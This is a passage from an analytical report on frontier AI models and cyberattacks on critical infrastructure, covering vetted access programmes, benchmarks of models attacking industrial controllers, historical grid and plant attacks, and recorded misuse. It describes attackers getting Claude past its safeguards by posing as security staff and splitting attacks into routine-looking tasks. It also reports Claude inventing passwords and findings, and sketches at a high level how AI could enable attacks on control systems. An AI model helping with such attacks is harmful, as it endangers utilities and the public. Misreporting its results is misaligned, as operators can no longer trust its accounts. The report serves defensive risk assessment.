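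Limiting access to a small group leaves the developer to choose which defenders get help. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, on top of the first 50 or so. A large software company in the first group could protect products that millions of people use. A town's water utility outside the project would benefit only if its equipment contained software that members were checking.

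In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its other vetting scheme into one Cyber Verification Program. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes its three tiers:

- The Defense tier is for work such as responding to incidents and analysing malicious software. Operators of critical infrastructure can apply, as can researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
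- The Red Team tier adds authorised break-in tests and admits only organisations.
- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions. It admits a small group authorised to test safety-critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets each member together with the US government.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the public models, which everyone else gets, block most cyber work. The tiers supply some of the context that a filter lacks, since Anthropic knows who each member is and what work they have permission to do. They also give the loosest safeguards to people who work on the most dangerous targets. That makes sense for defence, but an intruder who took over one of those accounts would gain far more than from an ordinary one. The number of members and the number of flaws they find don't measure how far vetting reduces misuse, and whether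 the reduction is enough depends on the risk that remains.

### When a blocked user goes elsewhere

Anthropic reports that tests by its own staff and by government and private teams found Fable 5's safeguards substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. A user whom Fable 5 blocks may therefore turn to a model with weaker safeguards. Such substitution reduces the total harm that safeguards prevent. In the water example, safeguards cut the harm that the model added from $20 million a year to $5 million. If a third of the prevented harm occurred through a rival's model instead, the total would be $10 million a year, but the developer could still correctly report $5 million for its own model.

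In the Amazon case, Anthropic gave the same task to several other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Blocking Fable 5 on that task therefore gave no protection against a user who was willing to switch models. This result does not extend to the harder tasks for which Anthropic restricted Mythos, where Anthropic says no other model was as effective.

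Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. In one of its illustrations, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then but would score zero now, because every scanner detects the flaw. A falling score is reassuring when defenders have caught up, but less so when rival models have become equally capable, because attackers then have more sources of help.

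### Open and stolen weights

Open-weight models are the hardest substitutes to control. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot monitor them, ban them or replace their copies with a repaired version. Users can switch off any filters that came with the model and train away its refusals. Zhang therefore calls such releases irreversible. Zhang also reports that government bodies in the UK and the US recognise restricting these releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict them.

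Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the best open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2 came seven months after Opus 4.5 and did about equally well on AISI's corporate range, which fits this estimate. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. From then on, the safeguards on Mythos Preview, however well they worked, would do little to keep that level of ability from attackers.

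Keeping a model for internal use lowers the risk of misuse only as far as the company can protect the weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters, identity checks or monitoring, and the developer might not find out. Few groups could both steal a frontier model and afford the hardware to run it, but those few would probably be among the most dangerous users.

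### Time to patch

A common argument for safeguards is that even if they only delay attackers, they give defenders time to repair their systems. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted this argument in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published the day Anthropic announced the project. The results since then give it some support. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because its survey covered only some partners.

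Those flaws have been found but not necessarily fixed, and a flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix. When Anthropic (2026) launched a programme in October to protect critical infrastructure and open-source software, it conceded that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, cited by the security news site CyberScoop, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

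Partial patching also lowers an attacker's chance of success by less than the share of routes closed. In the earlier example of ten routes that each work 10% of the time, closing five lowers the attacker's chance of getting in from 65% to 41%. Defenders have to close eight to bring it down to 19%.

Publishing a patch can increase the danger for those who are slow to install it, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for a Windows flaw that was already public. A software company that updates its servers overnight may stay ahead of attackers with such a model, but a utility that waits for its yearly maintenance shutdown could be exposed for months to a flaw that might otherwise have gone unnoticed outside Glasswing.

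## How could a model help someone attack essential services?

A water utility may leave a known flaw unfixed until its yearly shutdown because the flaw is in its operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. OT includes sensors, the screens that operators watch, and programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The utility's office network handles email, bills and staff records. If an intruder wrecks that network, the utility loses data and money, but the water usually keeps flowing. To stop the water, an attacker normally has to reach the OT and know what to do there, and a model could help with both.

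### Why control systems are hard to protect

Control equipment often runs day and night and stays in service for decades, whereas a company can replace its office computers every few years. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI affects infrastructure security, lists continuous operation, short windows for testing and ties to old equipment among the constraints that operators face. Operators are reluctant to restart a pump controller while it is in use to test a patch, and some older devices no longer get patches.

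Sabin (2026) explains in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that industrial systems can also be sensitive to unexpected traffic. Even a failed attack can therefore interrupt a service. The formula for expected annual harm counts only successful attacks, so it leaves out some of the harm from attacks on OT.

Operators usually protect old devices by keeping them on a separate network that outsiders cannot reach. A device connected straight to the internet lacks that protection, and strangers look for such devices all the time. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) cites a count by the security company Cato Networks of more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial controllers between September and November 2025. The requests went to 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries, but attempts to change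 something on a controller came from only one machine. Searching for exposed controllers already took little effort before AI. Greig's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026) reports an August 2026 warning from US agencies that attackers were aiming AI-generated tools at these controllers.

Small operators are the least able to respond. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion piece, says that about 80% of US water systems lack basic cyber hygiene. About 45,000 of the country's systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and few of them can afford a security specialist.

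### The stages of an attack

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, separates the intrusion from the attack on the physical process. An attacker who completes only the intrusion has not yet affected anyone's power. The table divides the work into smaller parts.

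| Stage | What limited attackers before AI | What a model mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | The time needed to study each organisation | More targets |
| Reaching the control network | Finding the few links between office and controls, and getting past the barriers on them | Time saved, and enough expertise to recognise a link |
| Understanding the process | Engineering experience and knowledge of the particular site | Expertise, mostly of the general kind |
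| Causing an effect | Skilled people at the controls, and a way to rehearse | Some expertise, and more targets if the model can act alone |
| Keeping it going | Operators who switch to manual control and make repairs | Little at any one site |

The attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors on December 23, 2015, the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut, went through all five stages. The attackers got in by emailing infected documents to office staff. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on OT security, dates the groundwork to May 2014, while SANS and E-ISAC trace it to a campaign in the spring of 2015 that reached many Ukrainian organisations. Such a campaign needs people who can write convincing emails. A model can write thousands of them, but the 2015 emails worked without one, so at this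 stage a model mostly helps attackers write more emails.

The attackers stole passwords from the office computers and used them to enter the control network. An attacker who has never seen a control system might not notice the way in. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. Anthropic's Claude identified a link to the control system for an attacker who had not been looking for one, but the attempt to get through it failed. Dragos found that the model saved time but gave the attacker no new industrial capability.

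The attackers who targeted Ukraine's electricity distributors probably had six months or more to study the companies' systems. SANS and E-ISAC consider this long reconnaissance, and the coordination it made possible, a greater strength than any of the attackers' software. They also think the attackers did a good deal of testing out of sight. A model can reduce the time attackers spend reading, but it does not give them a copy of the victim's equipment to practise on.

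The malicious software that investigators found after the attacks on three Ukrainian power companies could not have cut the power by itself. Several people remotely took over the operators' controls and opened breakers at more than 50 substations. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. The number of skilled people therefore limited how many companies the group could hit at once. A model that could operate the controls by itself would relax this limit, if the attackers trusted it with an operation they might get to try only once.

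To prolong the outage, the attackers wiped computers, disabled devices at substations and, in one case, flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report it. About 225,000 customers lost power. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, but two months later they were still running under constraints. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the national power system as low because the outage was short and affected only a small share of Ukraine's customers.

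### Attacks since 2015

A year later, an attack on a substation cut power to part of Kyiv and the surrounding area. The outage came to 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's nighttime consumption, according to the head of the grid company, whose remarks are reported in IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*. Engineers switched the equipment to manual control and began restoring power 30 minutes later. Power was fully back within an hour and a quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016).

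Dragos later concluded that the attackers also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. They apparently meant the blackout as a first step towards physical destruction. The attempt on the relays failed, and the outage lasted 75 minutes. It might have lasted far longer otherwise, because a utility can close an open breaker in minutes but has to replace a destroyed one.

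In 2017, intruders installed software known as Triton on a safety instrumented system at a Saudi petrochemical plant, which Hart Energy identifies as Petro Rabigh. Such a system can halt an industrial process to keep it safe, as MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains. The US Justice Department, quoted in TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*, alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working, which would have let them damage the plant and injure people nearby.

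The attackers' software caused a fault, and the safety systems shut equipment down. The podcast Darknet Diaries describes an earlier shutdown in June 2017, after which the manufacturer examined the controller and found nothing wrong, and the plant soon restarted. On August 4, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline, and E&E News reports that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens. The plant lost production but did not explode. The safety system had worked, but the attackers had been inside it for weeks and were discovered because of their own mistake. More reliable software might have stayed hidden until the attackers needed it, and current models are good at finding mistakes in software.

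The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 required no knowledge of pipelines. Criminals used ransomware to encrypt files on the company's business network and demanded payment. Colonial carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate that the company shut down the pipeline to keep the ransomware from spreading to the control systems. The pipeline was shut down for about five days, and filling stations in several states ran out of petrol. The damage was limited because the pumps and valves were intact, so Colonial could restart the pipeline as soon as it trusted its systems again.

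On December 29, 2025, during snow and severe cold, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the devices that connect the sites with the grid operator. The operator lost remote control of the sites, but they kept generating electricity. At the heat plant, security software blocked the attackers' data-wiping program when they tried to start it. The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says* cites a finding by Dragos that some equipment was beyond repair, although the transmission grid was untouched.

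The attackers had more success at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says they shut down its steam turbine and its water treatment. Staff first blamed a contractor, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. Staff began restoring the systems about two hours after the attack began, while the intruders were still active, and the heating never went off. Investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened. Other plants may therefore have had attacks that their owners still blame on ordinary faults, and counts of past incidents are probably too low.

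A senior Polish minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, while Prime Minister Donald Tusk, cited in Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, said the system had never been at risk. Tusk's account fits the evidence better for electricity, but the risk to heat is harder to judge because a single security program kept the attackers from disrupting a plant with nearly ten times as many customers as the one they did disrupt.

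### From a local fault to a regional outage

None of these attacks cut power for more than several hours, and any outages stayed local, in large part because of redundancy. Grid operators plan for the loss of any single large component, so that the remaining ones can carry its load. The Polish sites had a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of national output, according to ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*. The continental European grid, which includes Poland, holds reserves against a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. Even if all the sites had stopped generating at once, the loss alone would probably not have brought down the national grid.

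Redundancy works only up to a point, after which one failure can cause the next. Suppose four power lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, share a load of 300 megawatts, so each carries 75. If one fails, the other three carry 100 each, which is their limit. If a second fails, the remaining two would have to carry 150 each, so their protective equipment disconnects them and everyone loses power. This is called a cascade. An attacker would have to disable only two of the four lines, but both would have to be out at the same time.

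Failures can also spread between services. Water pumps need electricity, and power companies need communications to coordinate repairs. Thapa and colleagues add that shared software and data can carry a failure between organisations that have no physical connection. In Poland, attackers reached the smaller heat plant through wind farms that had no business relationship with it but used the same private mobile data network.

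A shared supplier creates a similar problem, because a method that works against one customer may work against all of them. Suppose a regional outage requires at least six of ten substations to fail together, and an attacker has a 20% chance of success at each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a regional outage is about 0.6%. With a 40% chance at each substation, it is about 17%, so doubling the chance at each one makes the regional outage about 26 times as likely. If all ten substations instead use the same equipment, and one method works either everywhere or nowhere, the chance of a regional outage is 20% even at the lower success rate.

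Most water systems are separate, so a failure is less likely to spread from one town to the next than it is in a power grid. An attacker targeting systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer would have to disable more than 300 of them to cut off water to a million people. That was hardly practical when every target needed a skilled person's attention. It would become easier if a model could do most of the work at each site, particularly where many utilities use the same controllers.

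How long an outage lasts depends heavily on whether staff can run the equipment by hand. In both Ukrainian attacks, staff quickly switched to manual operation, but SANS and E-ISAC caution that a similar attack might have a different impact in another country. In a survey reported by The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Manual operation also requires crews, and a company with enough for five substations may not have enough for fifty. Simultaneous attacks therefore make an outage longer as well as more widespread, and both add to its cost.

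### Does AI make a regional outage likely?

The main reason for doubt is that attackers need process knowledge, an understanding of how a plant behaves and what would harm it. Help Net Security makes this case using the security company Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks on industrial organisations. Someone who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer. But the makers of a sabotage program for Israeli water plants left its most important function unfinished, and a coding error made the program delete itself. Kaspersky's researchers call many such attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy". TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that the security company Waterfall counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025.

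That is good evidence about attackers who lacked strong models, but weaker evidence about the future, because a model can help with both coding errors and textbook engineering. A security specialist told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, likewise reports experts' view that the specialised skill needed, which used to deter attackers, is now easier to get. In tests published in October 2026, the best models produced plans for attacks on industrial systems in about 90% of attempts.

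A plan still has to fit the particular plant. Dragos observed after the Polish attacks that taking control of such equipment requires detailed knowledge of how its owner has set it up. Some of this knowledge is in drawings and manuals on the office network. The intruders at the large Polish heat plant had stolen sensitive operational information long before the attack, and a model could sort through such information much faster than a person. But drawings go out of date, and operators make repairs that nobody writes down. An attacker who relies on the documents may not discover the differences until the attack fails.

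It is also uncertain which attackers gain most. Cary and Cebul, in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, written before today's models, expected that using machine learning to model industrial processes would mainly help attackers who were already good. The Monterrey case suggests that general-purpose models help novices too, although the novice there did not come close to reaching the pumps. The strongest groups may already have had the knowledge they needed. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* credits attackers in 2025 with patience and awareness of industrial processes. Such groups lack enough skilled people to work on many sites at once, which a regional outage usually requires. If so, the largest increase in risk could come from attackers who were already dangerous.

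Physical safety systems are a firmer barrier, as long as they work without computers. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the computers do, but attackers can break into a digital safety system, as Triton showed. Steffenson, of the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that operators should design their systems so that a cyberattack can't cause the most catastrophic failures, instead of trying to stop every attack. This would limit the harm from successful attacks even if AI made them more common.

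However, safety systems protect people and machines by shutting the plant down, so they do not prevent an outage and may cause one. Process knowledge also matters much more for destroying a plant than for stopping it. Colonial's interruption was the longest among these cases, and its attackers never touched the controls. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong for attacks meant to cause explosions or wreck turbines, but considerably weaker for attacks that cut off fuel for a week.

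This evidence suggests that AI makes small and medium-sized attacks more frequent and a regional outage more likely, though still not likely in any given year. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on a handful of incidents, which reflect what attackers chose to do as well as what they could do. The groups best able to cause a regional outage have mostly worked for governments, which have to fear retaliation. A model could give some of the same abilities to people who do not fear retaliation, though it does not reduce governments' fear of it.

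## How do models perform in tests on industrial systems?

A lack of process knowledge has held many attackers back, and testers have begun to measure how much of it a model can supply. Six groups published results between April and October 2026. Their tests cover different parts of an attack: knowing how industrial equipment works, planning, gaining control of a device, and keeping a physical process in a harmful state. The best models have much of the general knowledge and can produce plans. Results on controlling devices and processes vary far more and depend on what testers gave the model at the start.

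### Knowledge of the equipment

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, April 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks involving digital substations. A substation is a site where a grid operator switches power lines and changes the voltage, and in a digital one the protective devices communicate over a network. Thirty tasks involved reading files that describe how a substation is set up, and 30 involved interpreting recorded network traffic. The other 21 were live tasks, which required the model to get information from an emulated device or change its state, for example by opening a circuit breaker. When a task required a change, the scoring program checked the device itself, so a model could not pass just by claiming to have made the change.

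The researchers ran the tasks with and without specialist tools, programs that turn a simple command into the format that substation equipment uses.

| Model | Files, no tools | Traffic, no tools | Live tasks, no tools | Live tasks, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 85.0% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 (open weights) | 80.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% | 75.0% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
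| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 76.7% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 23.3% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

Four of the five models did much worse on live tasks than on files when they didn't have the tools. The tools eliminated most of that drop, so the larger models apparently understood the substation well enough and mainly lacked a reliable way to communicate with it. The lack of tools would do little to stop a skilled group, which could write them once and reuse them. It would slow a novice more, unless the model could also write the tools.

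Keppler and colleagues also describe low accuracy on the live tasks with the highest impact, such as disabling a protective function. This can hardly apply to GPT-5.1 with tools, which scored 98.1%. But even that score is little evidence of whether a model could cause a blackout, because the devices were software imitations with no power grid attached, and opening a breaker only changed a recorded value. Real protective devices also differ between manufacturers.

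### Planning an attack

In October 2026 Frenos, which sells security products, published a study of how well ten models plan attacks on industrial systems. According to Sabin, the company ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to plan the steps to a given objective.

Three of the models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model had 252, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points on the 36.2%. The foreign open-weight model's lead over the best of those three frontier models could therefore be due to chance, but the top three models' lead over it could not.

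Frontier models might score below 32% because they lack the skill or because they sometimes refuse. The difference matters for residual risk because a jailbreak can overcome a refusal but can't supply a missing skill. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison or match the scores with results from other tests. This is a larger weakness than usual because a security company gains customers when operators are worried. However, Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers used a fairly simple set-up and that better tools could have raised the scores.

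Someone who has downloaded the best open-weight model can ask it for a plan as often as they like. If attempts are independent, three attempts give a 74% chance of at least one successful plan. The user must still recognise which plan would work. An engineer might be able to do that, but a novice would often have to try the plans to find out.

Frenos scored plans, not attacks, so its results do not show how many of the plans would have worked at a real plant.

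### Gaining control of a device

On September 1, 2026, the security company Forescout reported that its researchers had used Claude to attack a real controller in a test environment. They had already written a working attack on one programmable logic controller (PLC) and wanted to adapt it to run their own code on a similar PLC from the same maker. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the second controller but did not take it over. The researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded after they steered it past several false leads. The work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model use, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

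Claude then produced two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes. When it tried to improve them, it left the controller unusable.

The experiment doesn't measure uplift, because nobody timed the same researchers without Claude. The researchers had also solved the original problem themselves, and a novice could not have given the model the same guidance. Forescout's Daniel dos Santos said that Claude needed a researcher's help "to focus on what to exploit and how". Cybersecurity Dive links the test to attacks on controllers at US water utilities that summer, but only because the devices were of the same general type.

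The test's definition of success is also stricter than some attackers would need. An attacker who wants to control a pump quietly fails if the controller crashes, but a crash may be enough for one who wants to stop the pump. If the controller is ruined, the utility also has to find a replacement.

Forescout's researchers did not have to reach the controller through a company's network, but AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, includes part of that route. The range's seven steps begin inside a simulated network and lead through ordinary office computers to the control system. GPT-5.5 got stuck at the office computers, as the first version of Mythos Preview had, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

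AISI announced in May that the newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, completing it in three of ten attempts. A single model could therefore get through both the office and the industrial part without help, at least when nobody was defending the network.

### Sustaining a physical effect

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) tests what a model can do once it can reach a controller. In the water example, the test would begin after the man had reached the pump controls. The test used four real controllers from different manufacturers, connected to simulated processes such as filling a tank or heating a liquid. The model received a network connection, a description of the process, limited readings from it and a harmful goal, such as overheating. It had to work out for itself how to communicate with the controller and which of the stored values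 affected the process.

Each run allowed the model 100 actions and one hour. A run counted as a success only if records hidden from the model showed that the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds. The researchers had first confirmed that each process stayed normal when nobody interfered and that a prepared program could reach each goal, so a failed run can be attributed to the model rather than to a broken test.

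Five models made 48 runs each, and 75 of the 240 runs succeeded (31.3%). GPT-5.5 had 38 successes, Gemini 3.5 Flash 15, Kimi K2.7 9, Sonnet 5 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 5. The models also failed at different points.

| Point reached | GPT-5.5 | The other four models together |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 48 | 192 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 40 | 97 |
| Kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 38 | 37 |
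| Share of runs with such a change that went on to succeed | 95% | 38% |

Eight of GPT-5.5's ten failures came before it had changed anything relevant. Once it could influence the process, it nearly always reached the goal. The other models failed before that point in about half their runs, and after it in most of the rest. The need for process knowledge was therefore still a serious obstacle for the weaker models but hardly one for the strongest, at least on processes this simple.

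Most of the early failures involved two of the four controllers. The models obtained valid data from these in only 24 of 120 runs, compared with 118 of 120 on the other two. In a separate test with a software controller and one common communication method, the models changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and succeeded in half of them, about the same share as on the real controllers. The easier connection helped the models reach the process but not control it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar equipment slows such agents, but that operators should not rely on it for protection.

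At the later stage, the model succeeded in 57 of 90 runs when it could also see intermediate readings from the process and the state of the control loop, compared with 38 of the 90 matched runs without that information. An intruder who can watch the operators' screens, as the attackers in Ukraine could in 2015, might get a similar advantage.

The researchers counted refusals as failures, so the scores could understate what the models can do. But all five models obtained data from the easiest controller in every run, which suggests that they rarely refused at the start.

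These results weaken the argument that an attacker needs to know the particular plant in advance. GPT-5.5 had no list of which values did what, so it changed some and watched the response. It succeeded at least once on all 16 combinations of controller and process, but in all three runs on only nine of them. Its successful runs took a median of 38 actions. In a working plant, a series of wrong guesses could set off an alarm or trip the equipment, and the intruder might not get another try.

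PLCBench only simulated physical effects. In October 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells security services, published results from an isolated laboratory with equipment that could move. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that the models met every objective across eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The models could have met every objective while failing some attempts, and moving a machine does not necessarily damage it. Still, the result makes it harder to dismiss the successes in PLCBench as a product of simulation.

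### Where success drops

| Test | What counted as success | Best result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritBench, files | A correct answer about a substation | Over 95% | Any action |
| Frenos | A complete attack plan | About 90%, by three models | Carrying out the plan |
| CritBench, live tasks | A correct answer or a change on an emulated device | 98.1% with specialist tools | Real devices, a physical process |
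| Forescout | Running code on a real controller | Achieved with expert help | Reaching the device, working unaided |
| Cooling Tower | All seven steps of a simulated attack | 3 of 10 attempts | Getting into the network, defenders |
| PLCBench | A harmful state for 30 seconds | 38 of 48 runs | Reaching the controller, operators, damage |
| Booz Allen | The objectives of eight scenarios | All met | A plant in normal service |

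Across the stages from knowledge to physical effect, the strongest models tested in the spring and summer of 2026 had their largest drop in success between being inside a company's network and having usable access to a controller. The clearest example is GPT-5.5, which failed on Cooling Tower before it reached the control system, but sustained the physical effect in 79% of runs when Zhou and colleagues gave it a connection to a controller. The two tests used different equipment, so the comparison is rough. Weaker models had another large drop after gaining access, when they had to hold the process in the harmful state.

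If this is right, separating office and control networks protects a plant better than the difficulty of its engineering does. But the newer Mythos Preview and the models in Booz Allen's laboratory crossed from one network to the other, so this barrier seems to be weakening.

Multiplying the 90% for planning by the 79% for sustained effect would not give the chance of a successful attack. Frenos supplied information about the targets, Zhou and colleagues supplied the connection, and the two tests may have used different models. The product would also leave out the stage where the strongest models most often failed.

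The most important omission is operators and defenders. PLCBench had no operator to notice that a tank was filling too fast or to switch to manual control. Thirty seconds is a short time for a person to respond, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure how long staff would need. Cooling Tower, like AISI's corporate range, had no defenders. These omissions matter least for a small pumping station that nobody visits at night.

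PLCBench tested safety systems only partially. Its controllers had some protective logic, but certain harmful states were still reachable, and the researchers did not test an independent safety system or a mechanical relief valve. The results therefore support the claim that a model can push a process outside its normal range, but they are much weaker evidence that a model could make a vessel burst.

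The effect of a real plant's unknown layout is harder to judge. PLCBench hid the controller's settings but described the process, which had one controller and a few tanks or heaters. A treatment plant may have dozens of controllers from different decades that affect one another, so trial and error would be slower there. Simulating such a plant takes much more work than simulating a tank, but the tools for doing so are improving. In July 2026 the US Energy Department's cybersecurity office, CESER (2026), announced Stormbreaker, a test bed for evaluating AI agents in power systems and other OT.

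Other things being equal, newer models can do more than the published scores suggest. CritBench's best model was GPT-5.1, and Forescout used Opus 4.6, which did clearly worse than Mythos Preview on AISI's corporate range. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend. If only the older rate continued from GPT-5.5's release in April, the best models of December 2026 could handle tasks about three times as long as GPT-5.5 could. AISI measured the trend on ordinary computer systems, so it applies most directly to the route through the office network, where GPT-5.5 got stuck.

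## What misuse has been recorded so far?

Public evidence of misuse comes mainly from sources that each see only part of an attack. Developers can read what users ask their models to do, but often can't follow an attack beyond their own servers. The utilities, governments and journalists who describe the damage rarely know whether a model helped cause it.

### A largely automated espionage campaign

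In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

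People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The group got Claude to cooperate by posing as staff of legitimate security firms and by splitting each attack into small tasks that looked routine on their own. A filter that checks each request separately would have been unlikely to block these tasks.

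The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company traced the accounts, banned them, and notified victims and the authorities. This ended the campaign, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it may be a smaller obstacle with the models released since.

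Claude's share of the work does not measure uplift, because a well-funded state group could probably have made some of these intrusions with its own staff. Attacking so many organisations at once without Claude, however, would have taken far more people. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis published by Anthropic (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), later listed critical infrastructure among the victims. Both accounts describe theft of information, not disruption of services.

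### The threat reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The main cyber cases involved very different attackers.

| Who used Claude | What Claude did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group | Ran much of the phishing and data theft, and rebuilt malicious software when security products detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe; over 300,000 identity records taken from a North African government body |
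| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Looked for exposed passwords and keys, and did nearly all the work in one mass theft | Over a terabyte taken from a technology provider; data of about 200 organisations taken through one software supplier |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown flaws in security products, including while its users were away | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records taken |
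| A Russian-speaking criminal | Helped attack about 30 AI companies in four days | Access keys stolen from an AI supplier; every attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model failed |
| A French-speaking political activist | Developed attack code and helped manage other AI agents | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets; records of party donors and members taken |

Most of this harm was stolen data and extortion, but one case at an energy company came closer to affecting an essential service. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

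According to Anthropic, none of the attackers depended on an entirely new technique. They used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, as attackers did before AI. But one person could now handle dozens of victims, and some breaches took only two or three hours. AI's clearest effect on expected annual harm was to increase the number of attempts. People directed every step in several of the most serious cases, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm.

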